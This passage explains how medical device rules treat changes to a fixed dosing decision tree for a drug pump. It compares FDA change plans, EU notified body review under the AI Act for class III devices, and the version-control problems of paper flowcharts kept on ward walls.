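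Halving the dose step would solve the problem for this patient, because the pressure would go from 69 to 72.5 mm Hg and stay there. But the plan does not allow a different dose step, so the manufacturer can't release that change under it. The manufacturer would have to assess the new step separately and would very probably need a new FDA review, because the step affects how the pump controls a dangerous drug.

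In the EU, the manufacturer would have to ask its notified body to review a significant change to a class III device. The AI Act allows for changes that the manufacturer planned and the notified body assessed in advance, but only for systems that continue to learn after release. This tree stays fixed between versions, so the manufacturer could not rely on that provision. A hospital that edits the threshold may take on the manufacturer's legal duties.

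The publisher of the paper flowchart can change a limit from 65 to 70 without asking any authority. Old copies stay on the walls until someone removes them, so nurses on the same ward could follow different limits. Each copy should carry a version number and a date, and the hospital should record which version its staff used.
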